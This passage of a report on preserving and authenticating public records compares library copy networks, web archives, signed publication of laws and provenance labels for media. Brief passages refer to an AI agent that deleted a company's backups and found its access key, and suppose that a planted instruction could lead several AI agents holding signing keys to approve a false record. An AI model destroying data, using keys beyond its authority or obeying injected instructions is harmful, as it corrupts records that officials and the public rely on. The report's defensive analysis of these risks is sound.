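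A public archive would need to decide in advance who receives an alarm and what they may do about it. A browser can switch to another certificate log, but people who rely on the official unemployment rate have no alternative to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A court, an auditor-general or a legislature could demand an explanation, and could use two conflicting signed heads to establish the misconduct without trusting whoever reported it. But the heads contain only hashes, so someone outside the agency would need a copy of the records to see what it had changed.

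## Independent copies in web archives, libraries and offline storage

Suppose a statistical agency quietly changes last January's unemployment rate from 4.2 percent to 4.1. A reader who kept an old tree head can show that the table has changed since the agency logged it, but the log can't restore the original, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. A library that kept the old table can show that the figure was 4.2 and supply the original to anyone who needs it.

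Copies have saved whole collections in this way. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023 after 50 years, and its back issues disappeared from the publisher's website. In June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University put all 106 volumes online from copies they had kept, as the librarian Victoria Reich and the engineer David Rosenthal recount in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025).

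If only two copies of a table exist and they differ, the agency can claim that the library's copy is the one that changed. That claim is less believable if a second library has the same figure as the first, and much less believable if ten libraries do, provided that each collected its own copy. A logged hash settles the question faster, because the table that produces the hash is the one the agency logged, even if nine of the ten surviving copies are wrong.

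### Libraries that poll each other

Reich and Rosenthal started LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) at Stanford in 1998. Libraries had owned the journals on their shelves, but on the web they were renting access to the publisher's copy. LOCKSS gives each library a cheap computer that keeps its own copy and checks it against those of other libraries. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, set out how the checking works:

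1. Each library's computer collects the material from the publisher's website, with the publisher's permission.
2. About every three months, it calls a poll on each unit of material, usually a year's issues of one journal. It invites 20 computers, chosen at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with.
3. Each voter hashes its own copy together with values that are new for this poll, and sends back the result.
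4. The library that called the poll repeats each calculation on its own copy and counts how many votes agree.
5. If nearly all the votes disagree, it downloads the copy of one of the disagreeing voters, checks that this copy matches the vote that voter cast, and counts again.

The new values in step 3 prevent a voter from sending a hash it saved years ago. It has to read the whole file again, so a library that has lost the file cannot cast a valid vote on it. A log's consistency proof, by contrast, still succeeds after the operator has lost a record.

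In the simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, a poll needed at least ten valid votes, and up to three votes could be in the minority. If all 20 computers vote, the possible results are:

| Votes that agree with the library's copy | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 to 20 | The library keeps its copy |
| 4 to 16 | The computer raises an alarm and staff investigate |
| 0 to 3 | The library replaces its copy |

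A narrow majority never overwrites a library's copy. If eleven voters disagree with a library and nine agree, its staff have to contact the other libraries and find out why the copies differ. That takes time, so the system is practical only if false alarms are rare. Maniatis and colleagues simulated copies that each suffered unnoticed damage every five years, and the average library saw an alarm only about once in 120 years. In more than 200 machine-years of real testing, they had found only one computer whose unnoticed errors affected polls.

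LOCKSS also avoids long-lived secret keys, because its designers expect such keys to leak over the decades. It therefore has no equivalent of a log's signing key, which a thief could use to sign false tree heads.

### An attacker who waits for twenty years

Maniatis and colleagues tested the design against an attacker with unlimited computing power and network addresses. The attacker knows the system's settings and can instantly take over every library computer that has the same exploitable flaw. They considered attackers who aim to change a document unnoticed, to raise false alarms until staff stop trusting them, or to keep the computers so busy that ordinary damage goes unrepaired.

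The first aim, altering records without raising an alarm, matters most for public records. The attacker starts with some captured computers and behaves honestly for up to 20 simulated years. Libraries find new voting partners partly through recommendations from current ones, so the captured computers recommend each other. The attacker then votes for its altered version only in polls where it has enough votes to avoid an alarm.

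Random selection makes such polls rare at first. In the simulations, a library aimed for a list of about 60 partners. If 30 of them belong to the attacker and all 20 invited computers vote, the chance that at least 17 of the voters are the attacker's is about 1 in 8,000. If 40 belong to the attacker, the chance is about 1 in 33. The attacker therefore needs those years of good behaviour to fill the lists. To slow the attacker down, each library regularly adds a few partners that its staff know and have chosen.

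In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, an attacker that began with control of up to 34 percent of them never caused permanent damage, which Maniatis and colleagues define as bad copies on more than half the network. In those runs, staff-chosen additions made up 10 percent of the list after each poll. An attacker that began with 35 to 40 percent of the computers succeeded in at most 12 percent of the runs. When staff choices made up only 4 percent of the list, permanent damage became possible once the attacker began with about 23 percent of the computers.

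This attacker gains little from speed because it can change an honest library's copy through the voting system only when that library calls a poll. An AI agent that edits hundreds of files a second would still have to wait about three months for its next chance. But this limit does not apply to someone who breaks into the library's computer. The simulations assume that break-ins have already happened, and the voting rules do nothing to prevent them.

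### When every copy has the same weakness

The 34 percent figure depends on an assumption by Maniatis and colleagues that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw would affect only some of them. By 2025, Reich and Rosenthal acknowledged that this had not happened. The software was more complex than they had expected, libraries had few programmers to spare, and Stanford wrote nearly all of it. As with witnesses that share software, one serious flaw could give an attacker control of every computer in a network at once, and voting among those computers could not correct the problem.

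Real networks are also much smaller than the simulated one. The largest, the Global LOCKSS Network, has 80 libraries, according to LOCKSS's *Networks*. CLOCKSS, the closed network that saved *Heterocycles*, keeps its copies at eleven libraries in six countries, so four compromised libraries would be more than a third. However, a closed network makes it much harder for an attacker to join under invented names. The software has changed a great deal since 2003, so none of the simulated percentages describes a network running today.

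In *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues object that repairing copies by majority vote assumes honest participants, and that LOCKSS never checks what it collects against a trusted original. The first objection is somewhat too strong, since LOCKSS requires far more than a majority, but an attacker that controls nearly every copy will still win the vote. The second is harder to answer. If an agency alters a report before any library collects it, all the libraries will store the altered report and every poll will confirm it.

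Maniatis and colleagues knew that publishers did not sign their articles, so the best evidence available was agreement among libraries that had each collected the material separately. Such agreement shows that no library received a special version and that nobody has changed the copies since. If an agency alters a report after half the libraries have collected it, polls comparing the libraries' copies will show disagreement and raise alarms.

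This evidence is weaker when the libraries' copies all come from a single collection. Eleven Canadian academic libraries preserve Canadian federal government documents in a LOCKSS network. Reich and Rosenthal explain that the libraries first collect the documents with Archive-It, a service of the Internet Archive, and then move them into the network. The eleven copies protect each other against later changes, but if Archive-It had collected a wrong version, all eleven libraries would have it.

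A reader may also not see the preserved copy. In the original design, a library's computer shows its own copy only when the publisher's page is unavailable. The polls compare the libraries' copies with each other. If a publisher replaces an article with an altered one at the same address, a reader will get the altered version even though the library still has the original.

### Why the same archived page gives different hashes

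Web archives hold far more public records than LOCKSS does, but outsiders have trouble checking them. In April 2018, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid and her lawyers claimed that someone had fabricated old posts on her blog or the archived copies of them. The Internet Archive denied that its copies had been hacked. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out that an independent check showing the pages had not changed would have strengthened the denial.

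Archive staff can check a file's fixity (whether it has changed since they stored it) by hashing it again. Members of the public usually can't download the stored file. They get a page that the archive's software assembles on request from the main text and dozens of images, style sheets and scripts, and the software rewrites the links to point to the archive.

Aturban and colleagues tested whether an outsider could hash that page instead. They downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 public archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. For every download, they hashed the parts of the page and combined the results in a Merkle tree. They left out the archives' banners and, where they could, used the original text instead of the rewritten version. An unchanged page should have given the same hash all 39 times.

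Only 1,920 pages, or 11.55 percent, gave the same hash on every download. The rest gave at least two different hashes, and 2,670 pages gave a new one every time. About 40 percent of the pages had changed by the second download.

Most of the page changes described in the study had harmless causes. A stored page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service contained a script that picked one of three banner pictures at random. One archive used an outside service that disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Another kept changing the domain name in its own links. When the Internet Archive lacked an image, a visitor's request could prompt it to fetch the image from the live web, which changed the archived page. One collection moved to a new address twice during the study. WebCitation, the archive with the most stable pages, stored few or no scripts, so it also displayed many pages badly.

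The test was so strict that a different picture or technical header changed the hash even if every word stayed the same, so the 88 percent is not a rate of tampering. The practical result is still discouraging, because a forged sentence would cause the same kind of mismatch as a rotating banner. Comparing the wording works better, as Freilich and Kesselheim showed with the health datasets, but it takes more effort and requires a second copy.

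The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its stored files. These are less useful than they could be, because two identical pages can have different stored hashes if different programs collected them, and the Archive usually rewrites pages before displaying them.

Researchers have also found ways to make an archived page display something it never contained, without changing the stored file. Aturban and colleagues describe earlier work by Lerner and others, who found that some pages in the Wayback Machine still loaded pieces from the live web, so whoever controlled those addresses could affect what a reader saw. Pieces missing from the original capture and collected years later raised a similar problem. The Internet Archive responded by instructing browsers to load content only from approved addresses. That closed some gaps, but Aturban and colleagues warn that live content can still get into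 archived pages there and in other archives. Readers who find a page surprising can look for a capture in another archive or ask the archive for the stored file.

### Copies of US federal data since 2025

Librarians and volunteers have made many new copies of US government data since late 2024. Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab ran the largest effort to copy datasets, aiming to include everything listed on data.gov, the federal government's central data catalogue. In its launch announcement on February 6, 2025, the lab reported more than 311,000 datasets, totalling 16 terabytes, and promised daily additions (Library Innovation Lab, 2025). By October, the collection had grown to 17.9 terabytes and had a public search page.

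Each dataset comes in a package with a list of hashes, the catalogue's description, a record of the web requests that fetched the files, and the lab's digital signatures. Hardy's *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance* explains that the signatures attest to a faithful copy. They stay valid wherever a reader downloads the package, but the agency did not sign anything, so readers have to trust the lab that its copy matched the government's file. A matching copy made by someone else would support the lab's claim.

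If the lab downloads a dataset again, it stores the new version alongside the old one. A researcher can then compare two versions of a spreadsheet number by number, which Freilich and Kesselheim did not do in their study. This reveals an edit only if the lab collected the first version before the edit. The lab gathered its initial collection between November 19, 2024, and February 6, 2025. Some files therefore date from after the change of administration on January 20, so each file's collection date matters.

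According to the Library Innovation Lab's technical description, the lab's program collected only files that the catalogue linked to directly, although the launch announcement called the archive complete. Many catalogue entries link instead to a web page where the user has to look for the data, so someone has to gather those files separately. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much of the data is safe.

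Reports often state that the federal government removed 3,000 datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) traces that figure to the counter on the data.gov catalogue. The counter fell by about that number in the administration's first weeks, but the paper calls it a poor measure of terminations. The Data Rescue Project, a clearing house for volunteer efforts, says an exact total is impossible to give. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data*, the law covers how agencies add information to the catalogue but not whether or how they may remove it. An old copy of the catalogue at least shows what the government once offered.

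Other groups have spread the copies more widely. In *SciopStories for WDPD2026*, Henrik (2026) lists twelve datasets shared on SciOp, a site for rescued data. One is the education research database ERIC, which now exists in several places, only one of them under the US government's control. Another is a set of maps of national infrastructure used in disaster planning, which the government no longer makes publicly available. An outsider can still compare the official version of ERIC with the copies, but can only compare copies of the maps with each other.

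Copies held abroad add protection because a government that could pressure every institution at home to alter its copy would have much less power over a foreign one. *Preserving At-Risk US Federal Data at the University of Cambridge* (Cook, 2026) describes a British university library's part in preserving US data.

### Fewer archives and fewer pages to collect

Many of these copies come from the same few places. The Internet Archive supplied most of Freilich and Kesselheim's old versions. It also helps run the End of Term Web Archive, which captures federal websites when a presidential administration ends, and the Canadian libraries use its Archive-It service. The 17 archives that Aturban and colleagues studied included the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and Archive-It, as well as an Egyptian library's copy of the Internet Archive. One repository at the University of Michigan holds most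 of the more than 1,000 datasets in the Data Rescue Project's portal.

Reich and Rosenthal argue that large digital systems cost less to run per file and attract more users, so even projects that begin with many equal participants tend to become centralised. A small library is also unlikely to protect a server better than a large archive would. But if one archive supplied nearly every old copy, an attacker would need to alter only that archive, and readers might have no other copy to check an altered record against.

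In October 2024, attackers stole data on about 31 million of the Internet Archive's user accounts, and a flood of traffic forced its website offline. The Wayback Machine returned within days, at first without the ability to save new pages. Brewster Kahle, the archive's founder, said its data had not been corrupted. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders had no practical way to confirm this for the whole collection, because they could not hash the stored files and most displayed pages do not produce the same hash each time they are loaded. While the site was down, researchers who relied on it lost access to their evidence.

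Some publishers have since reduced what archives can collect. Reddit said in August 2025 that it would block the Wayback Machine from most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit users' posts from the archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that The New York Times was blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and that The Guardian had limited their access, also out of concern about AI companies. Newspaper articles can help verify government records because they quote them. An article from the day a statistic came out is independent evidence of the figure, unless the newspaper later edits the article and no archive has the original.

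LOCKSS does not get around such blocks because it collects only with the publisher's permission, which Reich and Rosenthal say the largest academic publishers were never happy to give. Those publishers eventually paid for CLOCKSS instead, so publishers now provide 70 percent of its income.

AI companies' crawlers also burden the libraries that hold copies. University libraries told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that persistent bots had knocked entire collections offline, including government documents (Price, 2026). A library could respond by restricting access, but this would also make it harder for honest outsiders to compare copies in bulk.

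### Disks on a shelf, microfilm and paper

An intruder on the network, however capable, cannot reach a disk in a locked cupboard. An unplugged drive would have survived the AI agent that deleted PocketOS's backups. An offline copy can also reveal deletions. If an agency removes a year of reports from its website and the index, a library with last year's disk can list the missing reports.

An offline drive is only as current as its last update. Suppose a library copies an agency's files to the same drive every month. If someone alters a table and nobody notices before the next copy, the library will overwrite its unaltered version with the altered one. Keeping several dated drives avoids this, but the library then has more drives to store and test.

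Testing an offline copy also takes time. A disk that reads 200 megabytes a second would need about 25 hours to read the 17.9 terabytes of Harvard's collection once. Somebody has to connect the disk to a computer for the test, and an intruder who controls that computer could change the files or falsify the result. Using a separate machine that never goes online reduces this risk, as does using a device that blocks writing to the disk.

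Maniatis and colleagues rejected offline backups for LOCKSS because of the staff costs and because readers would not wait for someone to fetch a disk. They also judged write-once media, such as recordable CDs, whose data cannot be changed once stored, to be at least as unreliable as ordinary disks. In their own network, the CDs that held the software caused the vast majority of errors. Their argument is convincing for a journal that readers want today, but less so for a reserve copy that a library opens only when the online copies disagree, because a day's delay would then hardly matter.

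Archives would still need several copies even if they used more durable materials, such as glass or synthetic DNA. Reich and Rosenthal point out that a single copy on any material remains exposed to fire, flood and a dishonest employee. They also expect archives to move data to denser media long before the old media wear out, because that saves money. Each move requires a computer to read and rewrite the whole collection, so an altered file could replace the original then unless someone checked the hashes before and after.

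People can read paper and microfilm without software. Microfilm holds greatly reduced photographs of pages, which can be viewed with just a lens and a lamp. A forger would have to physically replace the reel. The US government once distributed its printed documents to more than 1,000 libraries through the Federal Depository Library Program. To withdraw a document, it had to ask the librarians, so many people knew about the request even if they all complied.

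The protection that scattered library copies provide is shrinking because the depository program is moving to an all-digital format, a change described in LOCKSS's *US Government Shutdown Brings the Spotlight Back to Preservation Efforts* (2025). Since 2008, a group of libraries has run a LOCKSS network called USDocs to recreate those scattered copies for publications on the government website govinfo.gov. Librarians have their own copies again, but the computers that hold them run the same software.

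Paper works much better for a law or a monthly press release than for a dataset. At 500 figures to a page, a table of a million numbers takes 2,000 pages, and anyone comparing it with the online version has to scan it and correct the scanning errors. If Harvard's collection were all plain text, it would fill about six billion pages.

The hashes are far smaller. At 64 characters each, the hashes of 311,000 datasets would fill about 6,600 pages, which a library could print and shelve. A reader could then check any copy of a dataset against its printed hash without trusting the disk or the network. A single top hash for the whole collection would fit on one line, but a reader could check a dataset against it only if somebody had also kept an inclusion proof for that dataset.

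## Signed publication and provenance labels

Libraries can confirm that their copies of a law match, but this doesn't prove that the legislature published that text. If the publisher digitally signs each version, readers can use the publisher's public key to check a copy from a library, a newspaper or a stranger's website without having to trust the host.

### How fourteen jurisdictions sign their laws

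The Archive Framework (TAF), which Vaderna and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, does this for official law. Fourteen US jurisdictions use it, including Washington, D.C., the cities of Baltimore and San Mateo, and eight tribal governments. Its designers assumed that an attacker might fully control the site that hosts the law.

TAF combines two existing tools. Git, a program that software developers use to keep successive versions of their files, identifies each version by a hash that depends on both the files and the version before. The Update Framework, which companies such as Google and Amazon use to protect software updates, sets rules for who must sign what. Publishing an amendment takes four steps:

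1. Staff add the new text to the collection of laws, and Git calculates a hash for the new version.
2. Staff enter that hash in a separate set of records, along with dates such as the day the amendment takes effect.
3. The people who hold the signing keys plug in small hardware devices containing those keys and sign the records.
4. A reader's software downloads the laws and the records and checks every new version in order. If one fails, the software stops and keeps the last valid version.

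Threshold signing requires several people to sign a publication. If three of six key-holders must sign, a thief with two keys can't publish, and the publisher can lose three keys and still publish. Witness thresholds work by the same arithmetic, but a witness confirms only that a log has grown properly, while a key-holder approves the text. TAF's designers encourage publishers to set a signing threshold and keep the most important keys offline. Staff can replace a lost or stolen key with a single command.

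The signed dates let a reader look up the law as it stood on a given date, such as January 1, 2023. When a publisher corrects the text of a past law, TAF keeps both the version people could read at the time and the corrected one, much as ALFRED keeps superseded unemployment rates. But the publisher chooses these dates, and no outside party confirms them with a trusted timestamp.

The software also can't verify that the first copy a reader downloads comes from the real city council and not an impostor. Vaderna and colleagues expect each library that joins the system to verify the source once, for example by contacting the publisher directly. They consider a hash posted on a website insufficient. Readers who download the law from that library can then rely on its check.

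### Seven attacks on the signed law

Vaderna and colleagues tested how the software responds to seven attacks:

| What the attacker does | What the reader's software does | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the law but not the signed records | Keeps the last valid version | Yes |
| Also changes the record of which version is valid | Rejects the signature | Yes |
| Also changes the remaining records, without the keys | Finds too few valid signatures | Yes |
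| Serves outdated records, using stolen lower-level keys | Notices that the version numbers or hashes don't match | Yes |
| Changes the dates attached to a version | Rejects the records | Yes |
| Deletes recent versions of the law and their records | Warns readers who have an earlier copy, but not new readers | Partly |
| Signs a false version with enough keys for every role | Accepts it | No |

A new reader can't detect the deletion because every remaining version has a genuine signature, and the shortened history matches what an honest publisher would have offered a few months earlier. A library that had already checked the missing versions would notice, and TAF helps by having each library keep a signed list of the versions it has checked. If libraries later disagree, the software can't decide which is right. Siding with the majority would be unsafe because, as Vaderna and colleagues acknowledge,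 the only authentic copy may be a foreign one.

They also write that they observed no silent acceptance in any of the tests, but their own table shows that the software accepted the false version signed with stolen keys and raised no alarm. They argue more convincingly that this theft would be hard, because the thief would need physical access to several people's devices or some way to coerce those people. Even if the theft succeeds, adding a false version leaves the earlier one in the history with its signatures intact. A reader who compares the two will see the change, but the software will not flag it.

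Checking the whole history is fast. A high-end desktop computer validated San Mateo's 3,346 signed states in 20.8 seconds, or about a minute including the download. Washington's much larger files took nearly four minutes to download, but validating their 582 states took only 3.6 seconds. After that, a reader's software checks only what is new, which took less than a third of a second for one San Mateo update. Cost and speed are therefore poor reasons for a city not to sign its laws.

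### A history that staff cannot quietly correct

Publishers had more trouble with the permanent history than with the cryptography. In their old systems, staff who found a mistake in a published law could overwrite it. With TAF, they have to publish the correction as a new signed version, and the mistake stays visible. Vaderna and colleagues report that staff generally came to see this as a benefit once they thought of the system as an archive. Even if a city published the wrong text for only a day, that text was official that day, and somebody may have acted on it.

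Some publishers were also reluctant to let outsiders read their collections, because access to their old databases had usually included permission to change them. Staff often saved test edits on their own computers, which caused errors because the local files no longer matched the signed ones. TAF now has an option that discards these edits and restores the last valid version. This is convenient, but staff who use it routinely may stop asking what caused the error.

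Preparing to sign also led several publishers to review decades of old law, and they found missing paragraphs and misnumbered lists going back to the 1970s. If they had signed the collections without a review, they would have authenticated text that contained these errors.

These accounts come from TAF's developers, who also trained the staff, so they may be somewhat too favorable. A study of how non-technical clerks replace keys and recover from mistakes was still in preparation.

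### Content Credentials for pictures and video

A city controls its law from draft to publication, but a photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a newsroom and several websites. Content Credentials are signed labels that record this history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry project with more than 300 participants, writes the standard for them.

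*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) divides a label into assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture or whether an AI system made it. The claim binds these statements together, and the signature covers the claim. Every label must record what was done to the file, such as creating or editing it, and include a hash that ties the label to the file. If an editor combines two pictures, the new label can list both as ingredients and record whether their labels were valid.

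The signer is usually a camera, a program or an online service with its own key and a certificate, like a website's, from an authority on C2PA's list of trusted issuers. A reader opens the file in a validator, a tool that checks the signature, the certificate's issuer and the hash. It then displays the signer's identity and the signed statements about the file.

The standard covers some documents as well as media. An agency can put a label inside a PDF report, but a plain text table has nowhere to hold one, so the agency would have to store the label separately. A prototype by Starling Lab's *Authenticated Change Tracking* project, with Reuters and Canon, shows how a custodian might use labels to record a longer history. It logs every crop, colour correction and caption change in the newsroom, anchors the log to a public ledger and embeds the history in the published photograph.

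### Labels that disappear in transit

A label protects a file only while it stays attached. C2PA's *Security Considerations* states that the design does not protect against someone removing the label completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots and most uploads remove it, and treats a label as evidence when present but draws no conclusion from its absence. Someone who wants to pass off an altered picture can therefore remove the label instead of forging one.

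The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether social platforms keep the labels on videos posted to them. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a label and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the label. Only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this.

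The news outlet Indicator ran a larger test the same month and found that five platforms correctly marked 169 of 516 posts containing AI-generated material. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest marked 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram marked 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

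These tests show that platforms read provenance labels inconsistently. The press standards body IPTC notes that Pinterest recognised the labels on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's, although both companies use the C2PA standard. An agency that posted a signed photograph on several platforms therefore could not assume that readers would see the same information on each. The tests don't measure how often a genuine photograph keeps its label, because they counted warnings about AI-generated content, and platforms base some of those warnings on other signals.

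C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the label in an online repository. An invisible watermark in the picture points to that copy, so a reader can recover the label even if a platform has removed it. Without a watermark, a search tool can look for a picture with a similar fingerprint, but the match may be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review it. NSA (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes the same combination. Recovery depends on somebody keeping the repository running, which is a serious limitation for a picture that people may need to check in thirty years.

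### Nikon revokes its certificates

A label can also be false and still pass the check. In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault in the function, according to a company notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that a flaw in one shooting mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

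Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that this only stopped more users from installing certificates, and did nothing about those already on cameras. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Revoking them all was the right decision, though hard on honest photographers. The same key signs genuine and false pictures, so the signature alone can't separate them.

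Revoking a certificate works only if validators check whether it has been revoked. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) opened one of Horshack's images in two validators months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's validator reported a valid signature and the other an invalid one, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Both were following the standard, which makes this check optional to protect readers' privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could download a list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less, but the standard forbids this.

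### Other faults, and the defenders' replies

Golaszewski and colleagues, including a researcher at the National Security Agency, found the Nikon problem and several others in the standard and the products built on it. A signer can exclude parts of a file from the hash so that someone can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location, and the researchers changed a photograph's recorded location without a validator detecting the change. They also found that someone could replace the outside timestamp on a label.

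Labels can also expire. A signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

C2PA answered some earlier criticism in its 2025 explainer, arguing that certificates have a record of more than 30 years in digital security and that faults in products are not faults in the standard. Signers can keep a label valid longer by adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, and can store evidence that the certificate was in good standing when they used it. C2PA also runs a programme that approves products and certificate issuers that meet security requirements.

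The reply about expiry is convincing, since someone could have added a timestamp to the Arizona image in time. The distinction between standard and product is less convincing, because a validator that ignores revocation still complies with the standard. Stored evidence that the certificate was unrevoked at signing would not have exposed the Nikon forgeries, because Nikon had not yet revoked it when the camera signed them. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the approval programme certified products without technical review.

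Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, is more cautious. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) accept that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance unless its hardware has a secure area for keys. They recommend that validators show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic specialists. The report's admissions carry some weight because C2PA's executive chair, Andrew Jenks, contributed to it.

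Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine picture appear synthetic or a synthetic one appear genuine. An official could use such an attack to discredit a real photograph without altering the archive's copy. Wider labelling may even help the official, because people could come to distrust any unlabelled picture, including most of those taken before labels existed.

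C2PA has fixed some of these problems. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. They also report that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also came with enforced security levels for signing certificates, so a validator can tell a well-protected camera from a poorly protected one.

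### Adoption in 2026, and Apple's alternative

The number of companies that make labels has grown faster than the number of places where readers can see them. Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in 2023, Adobe includes them in its editing software, and AI companies attach them to generated images. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Committee membership does not guarantee good practice. Meta is also a member, but in March Indicator found that it did not seem to be adding the labels to images from its own AI service.

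In September 2026, Apple introduced a different system for the iPhone 18 Pro. In a special camera mode, the phone signs the data at the sensor, and Apple's servers turn the data into a finished picture, which Apple signs. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA for certifying a chain of edits in which a failure at any point can go undetected, and for sometimes tying a picture to a photographer's identity. The new system gives readers one reference image to compare with whatever a newspaper or website later publishes.

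With Apple's Reference Image, readers must trust Apple instead of a list of camera makers and software companies. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the possibility that someone could photograph a screen. The sensor would have captured the picture, but the event on the screen might never have happened. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Gregory still welcomes the feature. His human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

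Provenance labels can expose the people who make a record. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from WITNESS about a filmmaker who wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but whose editing program supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests anonymous signing identities for such cases, though it accepts that they weaken the evidence. A news organisation could partly compensate by checking the source and then adding its own signature to the footage.

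### Advice to public bodies

The Canadian guide compares provenance to a notary's work. A notary confirms who signed a document and when, records this in a register, and can later testify to it. An outside service can do the same for a digital file. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises public bodies to choose a service that both they and their readers trust, and to consider whether the service will last.

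At a minimum, the guide recommends that a file's history go back to its publication and state whether the content came from a real-world device or an AI system. Checking should be simple enough for the general public and fast enough to be useful, since proving that a polling-place notice was genuine does little good after the election. The guide also warns that certificates and timestamps may not last the more than 25 years that some testimony needs. Because public provenance tools are still immature and can be costly, it suggests that organisations start with trials or their most important content.

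This advice is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish between types of public content. A city can already get a workable check at modest cost by signing its laws with TAF, so it has less reason to wait than an agency whose photographs must stay verifiable after they are shared on social media.

### A valid signature on a false record

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature on a C2PA label ties unchanged statements to a particular key but does not certify that they are true. If a survey gives an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent and the authorised officials sign a table listing 4.1 percent, every signature will be valid. C2PA says much the same, though Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some of its supporters have publicly promised more.

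A signature also can't reveal events that nobody recorded, such as an edit made before the first signature (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). A photograph's label may list three edits because only three were made, or because the photographer made a fourth in a program that doesn't write labels.

If the CDC had signed every version of its datasets, the ones relabelled in early 2025 would probably have had valid signatures too, because the people who changed them had a custodian's access. But Freilich and Kesselheim could have compared the agency's signed versions instead of relying on what the Wayback Machine had collected. A threshold signature scheme would also have required several officials to approve each change, and each of them could have asked why the change log was empty.

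### When an AI agent can sign

A signature shows which key was used but not who used it. If an official lends their key to an AI agent to handle routine updates, everything the agent signs will appear to have the official's approval. Giving the agent its own key is better, because auditors can then find all the versions it signed and the publisher can revoke its authority without replacing a person's key.

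TAF's threat model includes a dishonest insider who gains access to one signing device. An AI agent with one key is in the same position, and a threshold of three will stop it from publishing alone. But the threshold doesn't ensure that the signers judge independently. If three agents built on the same model each hold a key, a single planted instruction could cause all three to sign.

An agent cannot use a key stored on a hardware device that is locked in a drawer. But TAF allows publishers to keep some keys in software, where an agent with broad access might find them, as the agent at PocketOS found its access key.

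An agent that only prepares the updates may not need a key. Vaderna and colleagues describe how staff finish their usual work, insert their signing devices when prompted and let TAF do the rest. This is convenient for clerks, but it makes signing without reading easy. San Mateo's collection has 56,890 files, far too many to read before each update, but Git can list the lines that have changed, and key-holders could check that list against the amendment the council passed. They would need to do this on a computer the agent doesn't control, or the agent could alter the list too.

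TAF also lets a publisher limit a key to part of a collection. An agent could sign changes to the website's layout, while only people could sign changes to the law. The layout still affects what a reader sees, so someone would have to review those changes too. If an agent with wider authority signs a false amendment, the publisher can revoke its key and issue a correction, but until somebody notices, the amendment will pass every reader's check.

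## Timestamps, and what happens when the cryptography weakens

If a city's key-holders sign a zoning ordinance today and date it March 2019, the signature will be valid. The date is part of the text they signed, and the signature shows who approved that text but not when. A developer whose building broke the rules in 2019 might benefit from such a backdated ordinance.

TAF, the system for signing laws, has this gap because publishers set the dates themselves. Vaderna and colleagues leave outside confirmation of the time to later work. An independent copy works as a rough timestamp, since a library that copied the city's laws in 2020 could report that its copy contains no such ordinance. A trusted timestamp provides similar evidence for a single file without requiring the outside party to store it.

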